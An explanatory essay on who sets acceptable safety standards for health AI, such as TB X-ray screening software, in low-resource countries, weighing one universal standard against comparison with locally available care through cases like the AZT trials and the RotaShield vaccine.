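# Who decides acceptable AI safety standards for health systems in low-resource countries

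## How a health AI tool reaches a clinic, and where its safety standard is set

Medical AI is software that has learned from examples to do part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, estimating a risk or advising on treatment. Companies develop most of it in high-income countries, and regulators there usually approve it first. Many of the clinics that could gain most from it are in low-resource settings, where trained staff, equipment or money for care are scarce. Most of these settings are in low- and middle-income countries, but wealthy countries can have them too, and some hospitals in poor countries are well equipped. Governments, the World Health Organization (WHO), donors and companies all have some say in deciding whether a tool is safe enough for low-resource clinics, and they do not all apply the same test.

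A clinic might have a digital X-ray machine but nobody trained to read the images. A supplier could offer it computer-aided detection (CAD), software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB). A radiographer takes the X-ray, the software returns a score, often between 0 and 100, and patients who score above a chosen threshold get a sputum test to confirm or rule out the disease.

### The decisions along the way

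The developer makes the first decision by specifying the disease, patients and kind of user the product is intended for. This statement of intended use does not bind governments, but every later assessor works from it. For TB software, a good deal depends on whether the developer offers the product to assist a trained reader or to replace one.

A regulator then decides whether the developer may sell the product in its territory. The decision is binding only there, and the regulator need not be in the developer's home country. For example, qXR, a program from a company in Mumbai, was one of three products that held a CE mark, the sign of conformity with European rules, when WHO reviewed the field in 2020.

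WHO's role is advisory. WHO (2021) recommended that TB programmes may use computer-aided detection (CAD) in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, but it labelled the recommendation conditional and the supporting evidence low-certainty. In June 2025 it added that six named products had met its performance standards after independent testing. The announcement, which the European AIDS Treatment Group reposted as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), describes WHO as "approving" the software, but this is not a legal approval. WHO also runs prequalification, an assessment of health products for international buyers and for regulators who wish to rely on it, but WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) states that WHO is not a regulatory authority.

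Funders attach firmer rules to their money. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the work against AIDS, TB and malaria in poorer countries, requires grant recipients to follow its quality policies when they buy health products. Its *List of Eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025) names three CAD products: CAD4TB, InferRead DR Chest and qXR. According to the Global Fund's *Medical Devices and Core Personal Protective Equipment*, recipients may buy an unlisted product if they can show that it complies with the policy. Another large buyer, the Global Drug Facility, is now choosing its suppliers. i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026) invites makers of TB software to show by 31 December 2026 that they meet the facility's quality and technical requirements. These rules don't legally bind countries, but where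 a grant pays for the X-ray machine and the software, they may still determine which standard the software has to meet.

The national regulator decides whether anyone may legally supply the product in the clinic's country. It can examine the evidence itself or use another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for its own decision, a practice called reliance. Some countries have no dedicated regulator.

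If the product is lawful, the health ministry or its TB programme decides whether public clinics will use it, on whom, and at what point in a patient's care, and the clinics the ministry runs must follow that decision. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit for TB programmes, describes several arrangements. The software can replace the human reader, read first and pass abnormal images to a person, or read alongside a person, with a referral if either finds something.

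The clinic is left to decide, for each patient, whether the image is good enough and whether to act on the score. Many rules require human oversight here, meaning that a competent person can check and override what an AI system decides. Our clinic bought the software because it had no such person. In a draft specification for TB software, WHO (2024) expects a trained radiographer to judge the quality of the image, which is a narrower task than judging the software's reading of it. Oversight can also weaken where it does exist. The UK medicines and devices regulator's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that users may check a tool's output less closely once they are used to its being right.

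### The acceptance standard and the operating cut-off

An acceptance standard is the requirement a tool must meet before it may be used, such as a minimum accuracy or a particular kind of study. An operating cut-off is the score above which the tool flags a patient, and a programme can change it after the tool is approved. People who argue about whether a tool is "safe enough" may mean either one.

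Some invented figures make the difference clearer. Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have TB.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. If the software flags 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90%, and two sick people go home.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test clears. If it clears 686 of the 980 healthy people, its specificity is 70%, and the other 294 need a sputum test they could have done without.

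Now the programme raises the cut-off. The software and its approval stay the same, but the software flags fewer people. Sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity rises to 85%, so the clinic does 147 fewer sputum tests and misses two more people with TB.

For WHO's 2021 TB screening guideline, experts compared three software products with human readers. They set each product to 90% sensitivity and compared its specificity with that of people reading X-rays in the same studies (*3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*). The two ranges overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between them. Their recommendation also covers any other product that independent testing shows to be no worse than those three. This is a standard for accepting products, and it does not require clinics to run the software at 90% sensitivity.

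Many products come without a recommended cut-off, and in the studies WHO reviewed, the same product at the same cut-off performed differently from place to place. The toolkit therefore calls for each programme to calibrate by giving a sample of local people both an X-ray and a sputum test, then checking how many cases each possible cut-off would find and miss. Where 2% of people have TB, a programme aiming for 90% sensitivity would need to enrol about 6,900 people to find the 138 cases that the calculation requires. If it can use stored X-rays from patients whose TB status it already knows, 276 people are enough, though they may not resemble the people it will later screen. The final choice also depends on what the programme can afford and how many missed cases it will tolerate, which accuracy studies cannot determine.

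Whether 90% is good depends on the comparator, which could be a specialist, the local health worker, or no care. Suppose a radiologist would have spotted 19 of the 20 cases and a general health worker 13, with the same number of false alarms. The software, which spotted 18, is then slightly worse than the radiologist and much better than the health worker. If nobody had read the X-rays, none of the cases would have been found. WHO's experts noted that the human readers in their studies may have been more skilled than the staff who read X-rays in many clinics, so the comparison may have understated the software's value.

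A tool has clinical utility if using it improves patients' health, which accurate output does not guarantee. If only nine of the 18 people flagged get a sputum test and treatment, and the clinic's nurses would have found the same nine from their coughs and fevers, the software has helped no one, despite its 90% sensitivity. WHO leaves clinical utility out of its draft specification and assigns its assessment to health ministries and programme managers, who would need separate studies.

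A tool's performance can also change after approval as patients, equipment or the software change, which is called drift. For example, if the clinic replaces its X-ray machine and the new images are slightly paler, every score might drop by a few points. At the old cut-off, the software might then catch 15 of 20 cases instead of 18, which would lower its sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The clinic would not notice unless it sometimes tested people the software had cleared. Such checks are part of post-market surveillance, which means looking for faults and harm once a product is in use.

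### When software counts as a medical device

Everything so far assumes that the law treats the software as a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker says it is for. US law defines a device as, among other things, an article "intended for use in the diagnosis" or treatment of disease. TB software plainly qualifies. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text, may not, even if a nurse asks it questions she would otherwise ask a doctor. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), took a position early, in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It wrote that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one adapted or advertised by its developer for medical use probably is.

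ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is close to that line. It explains test results and draws on health records that users upload, but OpenAI states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Martin and Peile, Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) argues that this disclaimer should not be enough to keep the product from being regulated as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer intended use from a product's design and from what its maker knows about how customers use it, and OpenAI knows that people bring it their symptoms. The FDA has not adopted this view of how it should use its powers. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the agency had narrowed the range of wellness and decision-support software it oversees.

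The position may still change. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper had drawn hundreds of comments by November. UK guidance from July 2026 on AI scribes, which write up consultations, already gives disclaimers less weight. *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, reports that the regulator treats a phrase such as "not for diagnosis" as an inadequate form of safety warning.

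Before TB software can score one X-ray in a clinic without a doctor, it must satisfy a regulator, a buyer and a ministry. But a health worker there can use a general chatbot on their phone for advice on far more than TB, even if none of the three has looked at it.

### What the international guidance asks for

WHO's first guidance on health AI, in 2021, set out six ethical principles: protect people's autonomy, promote well-being and safety, be transparent, make someone accountable, include everyone, and build systems that are responsive and sustainable. WHO published guidance on LLMs and related models in 2024 and a new edition in 2025. This guidance asks governments to assign a regulatory agency to assess and approve such models for health care, as far as resources permit, and to require independent audits once models are widely used.

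WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) is the most detailed text on regulation. It asks developers to document a tool's intended use and training data, and to test the tool on independent data that represent the population and setting in which it will be used. It says that riskier tools should require stronger evidence, up to randomised trials for the riskiest, and that tools should be monitored more closely after release. WHO concedes that there is no universal agreement on how much clinical evidence a new tool needs before use, and says the document is "not intended as guidance or as a regulatory framework or policy".

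WHO observes that an AI tool in a rich country usually works beside a specialist, whereas in a poorer country it may stand in for a specialist the clinic doesn't have. A regulator may therefore learn little about the second situation from an evaluation done for the first. Tools can also lose accuracy where a disease is more or less common than in their training data. Regulators who rely on foreign decisions may need extra steps, such as a second test on local data. But representative local data are often hard to get, and developers may not bother to adapt a product for a market with little profit. WHO suggests that regulators in high-income countries could encourage developers to make these adaptations.

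In July 2026 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), WHO and the International Telecommunication Union published a joint guide, *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP*. Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* called it a landmark framework, entirely non-binding, and reported that it favours lower prices for poorer health systems, licences for local manufacturers, and sharing of performance data from diverse populations. Most of the guide concerns patents, trade secrets and routes to market, and it presents regulatory clearance chiefly as something that makes a company more valuable. It contains no acceptance standard for a ministry to use, and it refers readers to the 2023 WHO text for regulation in health care.

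A developer can follow all of these documents and still not have permission to sell its tool. They cover the questions a regulator should ask, but the developer needs approval from a regulator that is able to ask them.

### How many countries can check for themselves

Many countries have no regulator with that capacity. WHO rates national systems on a scale from 1 to 4, where maturity level 3 means a stable system that works well. In its April 2026 fact sheet, WHO reports that 70% of countries have systems too weak to oversee medicines and vaccines effectively, and calls the situation for diagnostic tests and other devices "even more concerning". TB software is a device, so the 70% probably understates the problem.

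At the end of 2024, 30 of 197 countries and territories had binding law written specifically for AI, and 27 of those were European Union members covered by a single act. Another 18 had drafts, 56 had non-binding guidelines, and 93 had nothing specific to AI. That last group included 82 of the 136 in the Global South and 11 of the 61 in the Global North. These counts are a limited guide to how well a country can regulate health AI. Staff and expertise matter more than statutes, because a country without an AI law may still regulate medical software well under its ordinary device rules, and an AI law is of little use without people to enforce it.

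This leaves two questions about the clinic's X-ray software. The first is how high the acceptance standard should be. Regulators weigh a product's expected benefits against its expected harms in a stated population. Software that misses two cases in 20 may do more harm than good if it replaces a radiologist, but it may save lives where nobody else is available to read the X-rays. That could be a sound reason for one country to accept a tool that another refuses, or it could be an excuse for a double standard, meaning different standards for people in different places without a good reason. The second question is who may decide whether a difference in standards is justified: the regulator that saw the tool first, WHO, the funder paying for it, or the government whose citizens will be its patients.

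## The case for one standard for all patients

Some people, who could be called universalists, hold that care must be equally safe whatever country a patient lives in. They think a clinic's X-ray software should meet the standard a hospital in London or Boston would require, and that neither a donor nor a health ministry may accept a lower one on patients' behalf. They developed this position for medicines and clinical trials, long before anyone sold diagnostic software, and most of the evidence for it comes from those fields.

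Universalists argue that two people with the same illness have the same claim to treatment that will not harm them, wherever they live. Ravinetto, Pinxten and Rägo (2018), in *Quality of medicines in resource-limited settings*, call this the "excellence approach" and illustrate it with a buyer who refuses to compromise on quality for any patient or community. On this view, anyone who wants a lower standard for poor patients has to justify it, and the usual justification is that these patients cannot afford better. Universalists reject that justification because poverty already keeps good care from these patients and should not also excuse giving them bad care.

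The case also rests on two predictions. The first is that sellers will learn where standards are low and send their worst products there. The second is that a low standard, once accepted, tends to stay, because a ministry or donor that can report patients served has less reason to pay for anything better. Ravinetto and colleagues see this risk in buyers who count how many people receive a medicine but not how many recover. Someone could accept the moral premises and doubt both predictions, so the predictions should be checked against the historical record.

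### Medicines made to the buyer's standard

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid charity, buys medicines for its work in poor countries and sends pharmacists to inspect the factories, who visited 180 sites over four years. Caudron, Ford and colleagues (2008) report in *Substandard medicines in resource-poor settings* that manufacturers who regularly passed the strictest inspections adjusted their production to the buyer's country. The same plant might use a high standard for strictly regulated markets and demanding clients such as UN agencies, an intermediate one for middle-income countries, and a much lower one for countries with weak regulators.

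Under export law, European authorities examined medicines for export to developing countries much less rigorously than those for sale at home. They often did not evaluate safety or efficacy at all, expecting the importing country to do so. Caudron and colleagues call this "impractical, even exploitative" where the importer has no means of checking, though it may be reasonable between rich countries. In 2004 an MSF doctor in Darfur reported fungus growing in donated bottles of intravenous fluid. The bottles had passed through three intermediaries, including a UN agency, and no other relief agency that was offered them reported a problem. Six months after the recall, searchers had found 2,200 of the 15,000 bottles.

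The audit finding is based on testimony from experienced inspectors and doesn't include a count of how many of the 180 plants ran parallel lines. In the surveys that Caudron and colleagues collected, between 8% and 48% of sampled medicines were substandard, but these surveys can't show how common parallel lines were because they measured the quality of medicines without identifying its causes. In a Nigerian survey, the contents of drugs labelled as Belgian, Swiss or British were about as inaccurate as those of the other drugs.

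Bate, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Poor-Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, came closer to testing whether manufacturers vary quality by destination. They analysed 1,470 samples of antibiotics and TB drugs labelled as made in India and bought in Africa, India and five middle-income countries elsewhere. About 11% failed a basic check of the active ingredient, mostly because they contained too little of it. Under-dosed drugs were more common among unregistered products in Africa than in the other places, even when the researchers compared the same drug from the same manufacturer. They concluded that Indian firms, or the traders who export for them, probably do vary quality by destination. The Indian government accused the researchers of a smear campaign when an earlier version of the paper appeared, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *India accuses American Enterprise Institute researchers of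 "smear campaign"* (2014).

WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) estimates that at least one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries is still substandard or falsified. In 2022, around 70 children in The Gambia died after taking contaminated cough syrup from India, which supplies 90% of the country's imported medicines, according to the Pulitzer Center. But a dangerous medicine is not always evidence of a double standard. Caudron and colleagues list an earlier case in which an Indian cough syrup killed more than 30 children in India, and weak oversight there is enough to explain it.

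Deliberate tiering, by contrast, is a clear double standard. Half a dose of an antibiotic suits a patient in Chad no better than it suits a patient anywhere else. The best excuse for tiering is that cheaper tablets reach more people, but Ravinetto and colleagues answer that under-dosed tablets don't treat the people they reach.

They also distinguish medicines that are risky by nature from medicines that are badly made, which is useful for thinking about software. A patient with no other option may sensibly accept a risky medicine. A badly made medicine nearly always has a well-made alternative, so the patient gains nothing from the extra risk. Software that misses two cases of TB in 20 because nobody yet knows how to do better resembles the risky medicine. A version whose developer skipped the testing, or left in a known bug for buyers who would not notice, resembles the badly made one.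 A developer has even less excuse than a drug company, since an extra copy of the good version costs almost nothing to make.

### The Dalkon Shield

The American company A.H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, in 1971. Its tail string was made of many fine filaments inside a sheath, and bacteria could travel up between them. Doctors reported severe infections, and some women who became pregnant while using the device died. Robins suspended US sales in June 1974 at the FDA's request but kept selling it abroad into 1975.

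The US government's aid agency had meanwhile bought Dalkon Shields for family planning programmes in poor countries. In 1979, Barbara Ehrenreich, Mark Dowie and Stephen Minkin reported in the magazine *Mother Jones* that Robins had offered the agency a 48% discount on devices packed in bulk and unsterilised. Health workers abroad were to soak the devices in disinfectant before use, whereas doctors in the United States received them sterile.

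A contraceptive with more side effects might still save lives in poor countries, where pregnancy kills far more women. That is a legitimate argument for a more lenient standard, based on the balance of benefit and risk in a stated population, but it does not justify using the Dalkon Shield, because other devices prevented pregnancy with less risk of infection. A woman far from a hospital or a supply of antibiotics was also more likely to die of an infection if she got one, so local conditions called for more caution and certainly did not excuse failing to sterilise the device.

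The case fits the universalist argument less well in one respect. US law did not require approval before sale for such devices until 1976, so no stricter entry standard protected American women. They did have a regulator that received reports of harm and could press the company to stop sales. Countries differed in how quickly sales ended once the company knew of the danger, and a common acceptance standard would not have changed that.

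### The AZT trials

The fullest argument about double standards in medicine concerned research. In 1994 an American and French trial, Protocol 076, showed that the drug AZT could prevent pregnant women with HIV from passing the virus to their babies. HIV infected 8.3% of the babies whose mothers took AZT and 25.5% of those whose mothers took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit was so large.

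The regimen was hard to copy in a poor country. Women started tablets between the 14th and 34th week of pregnancy and took them five times a day. They received the drug by drip during labour, and their babies took it as a syrup for six weeks. Mothers in the trial also did not breastfeed, which was unsafe where formula was expensive and the water dirty. Researchers therefore planned trials of simpler methods, mainly shorter courses of AZT, and in many of them the control group received a placebo. *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998) counts at least nine with US government money, five with money from other governments and one with money from the United Nations AIDS programme. In one of them, in Bangkok, women took AZT or a placebo twice a day from the 36th week and every three hours during labour, and the babies received no drug.

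Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe were doctors at Public Citizen, a consumer group that told the US health secretary that as many as 1,002 babies would die because of the nine American-funded trials. In September 1997 they argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that because effective treatment existed, researchers could not withhold it from women in Thailand or Côte d'Ivoire when they would never do so in the United States. They rejected the defence that local women received no treatment anyway, because that "standard of care" reflected what governments could pay at the prices drug companies charged, not any doctor's judgment of good medicine. They also thought the trials tested the wrong thing. In The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism*, Lurie said that researchers needed to know whether a cheaper, shorter course kept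 most or all of the benefit of the long one, and that the way to find out was to compare the two.

In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, an editorial in the same issue, Angell compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men for forty years. Defenders of that study had also argued that the men would probably have gone without treatment anyway. Angell feared that if researchers could give control groups only the care available locally, sponsors would run experiments in poor countries that their own countries would forbid.

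Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two US agencies paying for the trials, replied in the journal two weeks later. They wrote that the long course was unaffordable in Malawi, where treating one mother and child would cost more than 600 times the country's annual health spending per person. They argued that a ministry there had to choose between a short course and nothing, so a trial should compare those. They also quoted a Ugandan research official, who insisted that these were Ugandan studies, run by Ugandans for the good of their people.

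Part of the disagreement was statistical. Suppose a trial without a placebo found that 15% of babies had HIV after the short course and 8% after the long one. Transmission without treatment ranged from roughly 15% to 40% in different places, so a ministry that could not afford the long course would still not know whether the short one was better than no treatment. Detecting a smaller difference also requires a larger trial. By the usual formula, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial needs about 185 women in each group to distinguish a transmission rate of 9% from one of 19%, and nearly 900 to distinguish 8% from 12%.

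The results partly supported both sides. In Bangkok, with about 200 women in each group, 9.4% of babies had HIV after short-course AZT and 18.9% after placebo. In a similar trial in Côte d'Ivoire, where mothers breastfed, the figures at three months were 15.7% and 24.9%. The Bangkok result came out in February 1998, and the sponsors then stopped using placebos. But a trial in Thailand led by Marc Lallemant also succeeded, without a placebo group. It compared four AZT courses in 1,437 women and dropped the shortest when an early analysis showed transmission of 10.5%, against 4.1% with the longest. Starting the mother's treatment early and treating the baby for only three days worked about as well as the longest course. So the design Lurie wanted was feasible and answered his question, but not until 2000, more than two years after the Bangkok result.

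Perhaps both sides spent too much effort on study design. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?*, an essay on the dispute, objects that the argument over methods overlooked the fact that people could not afford existing treatments. Public Citizen later took a similar view, in a letter that blamed the unnecessary infections mainly on governments' failure to introduce short courses five years earlier, and much less on study design. Supporters of the placebo trials could reply that, five years earlier, no trial had yet shown that a short course worked.

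In 1997, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, said that every patient in a study, including controls, should receive the best proven treatment. Proposals to change it followed, and *Letter in the Lancet Responding to an Article on HIV/AIDS Prevention Trials* (Lurie and Wolfe, 1999) described them as attempts to weaken it. The 2024 version still requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo if no proven intervention exists. They may also use a placebo or a weaker treatment if there are compelling scientific reasons and missing the best proven intervention adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The added risk is therefore measured against the best proven intervention, whatever care participants would have had outside the trial. HIV infection is irreversible,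 so the placebo groups in the HIV trials of 1997 would be very hard to defend under this text.

Unlike the manufacturers in the MSF audits, Varmus and Satcher gave a reason for treating the women differently. A universalist can answer that a lack of treatment excuses only those who could not have supplied it. The US government could have paid for the long course for a few hundred women in a trial, though not so easily for every pregnant woman with HIV in Africa. On this reasoning, a rich sponsor has less right than a poor ministry to cite local conditions as a reason.

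### Explainability where experts are scarce

Philosophers have debated double standards in medical AI mainly over explainability, meaning how far anyone can give reasons for a system's decisions. In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) separate two views. On the absolute view, medical AI must be explainable no matter how well or badly doctors explain themselves. On the relative view, which they prefer, its explainability should be judged against how doctors actually decide, which is often by rules of thumb. A stricter rule for software may still be fair, because software, unlike a doctor, cannot take responsibility for a shortcut. But they warn that needlessly high demands can keep a promising tool out of clinics, and suggest certifying AI much as regulators approve medicines, on evidence that it works reliably.

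Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022), in *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, consider how explainable medical software should be in places with few experts. Developers build most decision-support systems for hospitals with plenty of experts, so the usual requirement is that a system be at least as explainable as the experts' own decisions. Where there are no experts, people are tempted to lower the requirement so that patients get at least some care. To examine that temptation, the three philosophers add a second distinction, between local and global standards. In the TB clinic, a global relative standard might require that someone be able to justify the software's score as well as a radiologist in a well-staffed hospital could justify a reading. A local relative standard would compare the score with the decisions available in that clinic. An absolute standard,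 whether global or local, would make neither comparison.

They take the universalists' worry seriously but end by defending local relative explainability, which they call ambitious and practicable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the debate, interprets them as allowing local standards until access to experts is equal. A universalist could accept that time limit more easily than the rest of their position. But taken literally, a local relative standard could require almost nothing in a clinic where nobody reads X-rays, because there is hardly any explanation there to compare the software's with.

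### The charge of colonialism

Recent critics also object to what they call algorithmic colonialism, or coloniality, in which institutions in rich countries take data from poorer ones, build tools on their own assumptions and keep control of the result. McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues (2025), in *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, warn of health systems that come to depend on tools they can neither influence nor adapt. They argue that nobody can deploy AI ethically where a health system lacks the staff, supplies and buildings to provide effective care. Even a perfect prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does not help a ward without antibiotics or fluids. They also think it wrong to power servers ahead of refrigerators and incubators, since more than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity.

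This sets a condition on the health system, regardless of how good the tool is. The case for that condition is strong where a ministry would pay for software out of its medicines budget. It is weaker where a clinic already has the X-ray machine, sputum tests and TB drugs and lacks only someone to read the images. A rule that made such a clinic wait for a fully staffed health service would do patients considerable harm.

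Maccaro (2026), in *Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism*, shares the diagnosis but draws nearly the opposite lesson about standards. She took part in four field studies in Benin between 2016 and 2024. Nurses assessing children with malaria often set aside the decision trees in imported phone apps and relied on what parents told them, the season and any recent travel. The apps' fixed thresholds made too little allowance for these. Maccaro treats the nurses' decisions as a reasoned refusal. Her observations show why nurses distrusted the apps, but not whether the children fared better without them. She wants digital tools to support local judgement without replacing it, and local knowledge to help shape the rules. She also objects that most ethical frameworks for health AI come from rich countries and present their assumptions as universal. One standard for everybody, written in Brussels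 or Washington, would be open to the same objection.

Supporters of a single standard need to explain who would write it. Bharali, Ogbuoji and Yamey, in *Setting Norms and Standards in Global Health*, report complaints that experts from rich economies dominated WHO's technical groups and neglected conditions in poorer health systems. WHO has since reformed the process. The complaints are still a reminder that equal protection for patients is a separate demand from an equal say for their governments, which is what the Ugandan official quoted by Varmus and Satcher was asking for.

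### What "the same standard" could mean

Universalists could be asking for the same rule everywhere, the same evidence, or the same result for patients, and meeting one of these demands doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a rule might require TB software to reach 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Among the clinic's 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have TB, software at that level flags 312 people and finds 18 cases, or about 17 sputum tests per case. Where only one person in 1,000 has TB, equally accurate software leads to more than 330 tests per case. Screening may therefore be worthwhile in the clinic and wasteful in the second setting, even though both follow the same rule.

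Requiring the same evidence everywhere means that each population should have products tested on people like them, with equipment like theirs. This protects patients better than applying the same numerical threshold. Countries could also no longer approve a product just because a strict foreign regulator had. But local testing costs money, and developers may be unwilling to pay for it in a small country with few buyers.

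The most demanding reading of "one standard" is that patients everywhere should get the same outcome. If half the people the software flags in a poor clinic never get a sputum test, while nearly everyone it flags in a rich clinic does, even flawless software cannot give patients an equal chance of treatment. A regulator that insisted on equal outcomes would have to reject almost all software or demand better software for poor clinics than for rich ones. Bharali and colleagues raise a related problem for WHO, which is whether the best treatment for a disease should be the global standard if only rich countries can afford it.

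The historical cases support a narrower claim than any of these. The tiered factories and the unsterilised devices were wrong because of things the maker controlled: how well it made the product, what it told buyers, and whether it stopped selling once it knew of a danger. A universal standard for AI could address these by requiring honest testing, the same corrected version for every customer and the same warning when something goes wrong. Each programme would still be free to choose its operating cut-off. The standard would not settle how good the software has to be where the alternative is no reading at all, which is the issue the AZT trials raised.

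### When refusal does harm

The main objection to universalism is that refusing an imperfect tool can also harm patients. If a clinic has nobody to read X-rays and no other way to find cases, refusing software that misses two of every 20 cases means missing all 20. A well-known precedent for this objection is the rotavirus vaccine that its maker withdrew in the United States in 1999. Ravinetto and colleagues concede the general point. They describe a "less evil" approach, in which a buyer who has run out of malaria medicine takes a small stock of unverified tablets because an untreated patient may die.

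Ravinetto and colleagues respond by allowing exceptions but making them hard to get. An exception must be temporary and based on a transparent risk assessment that independent experts complete before the political decision. WHO's Expert Review Panel does something similar for medicines that have not yet met every requirement, sorting them into four categories. In the first, it does not object to a time-limited purchase. In the third, it objects, but buyers may still consider the product if there is no alternative and the benefit outweighs the risk. In the fourth, it objects outright. Ravinetto and colleagues would also have buyers ask whether they would accept the same compromise in their own country, and whether a better option is impossible or only difficult. They add that harm from poor products mostly goes unnoticed, so buyers tend to underestimate it.

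Exceptions for medicines can be short because a stock-out ends when the next shipment arrives. A shortage of radiologists may last for decades, longer than any version of the software will be in use, so an exception that ran until the shortage ended would in practice be a second, lower standard. To prevent that, whoever grants the exception has to set a date to review it and be able to withdraw the software if the exception is no longer justified.

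## The case for judging a tool against local care

Supporters of judging a tool against local care consider it acceptable if it leaves patients better off than the best care they could otherwise get. They compare the tool with whoever would treat these patients without it, so a specialist in the capital is irrelevant to a patient who will never see one. Universalists think a clinic that accepts an imperfect tool is making an exception that someone has to justify. Supporters deny that this is an exception or a double standard, because they ask the same question everywhere and expect the answer to vary with the care available.

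Suppose that out of 1,000 people with a dangerous disease, specialists reading scans miss 40, a software tool misses 80, and the unaided staff of a rural clinic miss 200. Suppose also that all three raise the same number of false alarms. For every 1,000 people with the disease, a hospital that replaced its specialists with the software would miss 40 more, while a clinic that adopted it would miss 120 fewer. If a regulator banned the software everywhere because it performs worse than specialists, the hospital would avoid those 40 additional missed cases, but the clinic would miss 120 more people than it would with the software.

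The 120 is a net gain, and some patients may still be harmed. If the software misses only people the staff would also have missed, nobody is worse off. But it might instead find all 200 people the staff overlook and miss 80 they would have caught. The net gain is the same, but anyone who thinks harming a patient is worse than failing to help one will mind the second case much more. The clinic can limit such losses by referring a patient whenever either the software or the nurse flags a possible case, though this produces more false alarms.

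Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, compare an AI system with the "best, reasonably available" human who could have made the decision. Under this standard, a hospital cannot justify poor software by comparing it with its weakest doctor, but the software does not have to match a star diagnostician who cannot see every patient. They argue that a system slightly less accurate than the best available human may still be preferable if it is much cheaper, because the savings can pay for other people's treatment, or much faster, because some patients would die waiting for a slower diagnosis. They doubt that savings could justify extra deaths if the money were spent only on relieving headaches.

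Their measure of accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, works poorly for screening. In the TB clinic with 20 cases among 1,000 people, software with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would be right about 704 of them. A program that cleared everybody would be right about 980 but miss all 20 cases. A local comparison therefore has to count missed cases and false alarms separately.

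Some advocates think refusing to use AI is itself already close to wrong. Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, predicts that withholding generative AI from poorer health systems will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment, because the alternative there is often no care at all. The argument relies on studies in which AI matched or beat doctors at diagnosis. Vota adds the condition that AI must demonstrably outperform the available alternatives, and comparing it with doctors in a well-equipped hospital can't show that it would do so in a rural clinic.

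### The RotaShield vaccine

The best-known test of the local comparison involves a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes diarrhoea and infects nearly every child by the age of five, in rich and poor countries. Fluids usually cure even severe cases, so most deaths occur where children cannot get fluids in time. Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* that the virus killed about 440,000 children a year. They put a child's risk of dying from it by age five at 1 in 205 in low-income countries and 1 in 48,680 in high-income ones.

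The FDA licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, in August 1998. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, against one of 4,633 who received a placebo. Chance could explain the difference, and the FDA let Wyeth sell the vaccine with the blockage listed as a possible side effect. By July 1999, after some 600,000 children had received the vaccine, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while the agency investigated. In October its advisers confirmed the link and withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine, and Wyeth took it off the market. Early estimates put the risk as high as 1 in 2,500 infants, but later ones put it at about 1 in 10,000.

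CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (1999) warned that the decision "may not be applicable to other settings" where the disease did more damage. The table gives a rough calculation of how different those settings were. According to the National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision*, rotavirus killed about 30 American children a year, out of some 4 million born, and the vaccine prevented about 90% of severe disease. About 1.3% of American infants with intussusception died of it. *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*, a study from Burkina Faso, puts the figure as high as 25% in developing countries, where children reach surgery late. Nobody had measured how well RotaShield worked in Africa or Asia, so the table assumes 50%, the bottom of the range that later vaccines achieved there.

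| Per million vaccinated infants | United States | Low-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths by age five without the vaccine | 7.5 | 4,878 |
| Assumed protection against death | 90% | 50% |
| Deaths averted | 6.8 | 2,439 |
| Bowel obstructions caused (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 100 |
| Share of obstructions that are fatal | 1.3% | 25% |
| Deaths caused | 1.3 | 25 |

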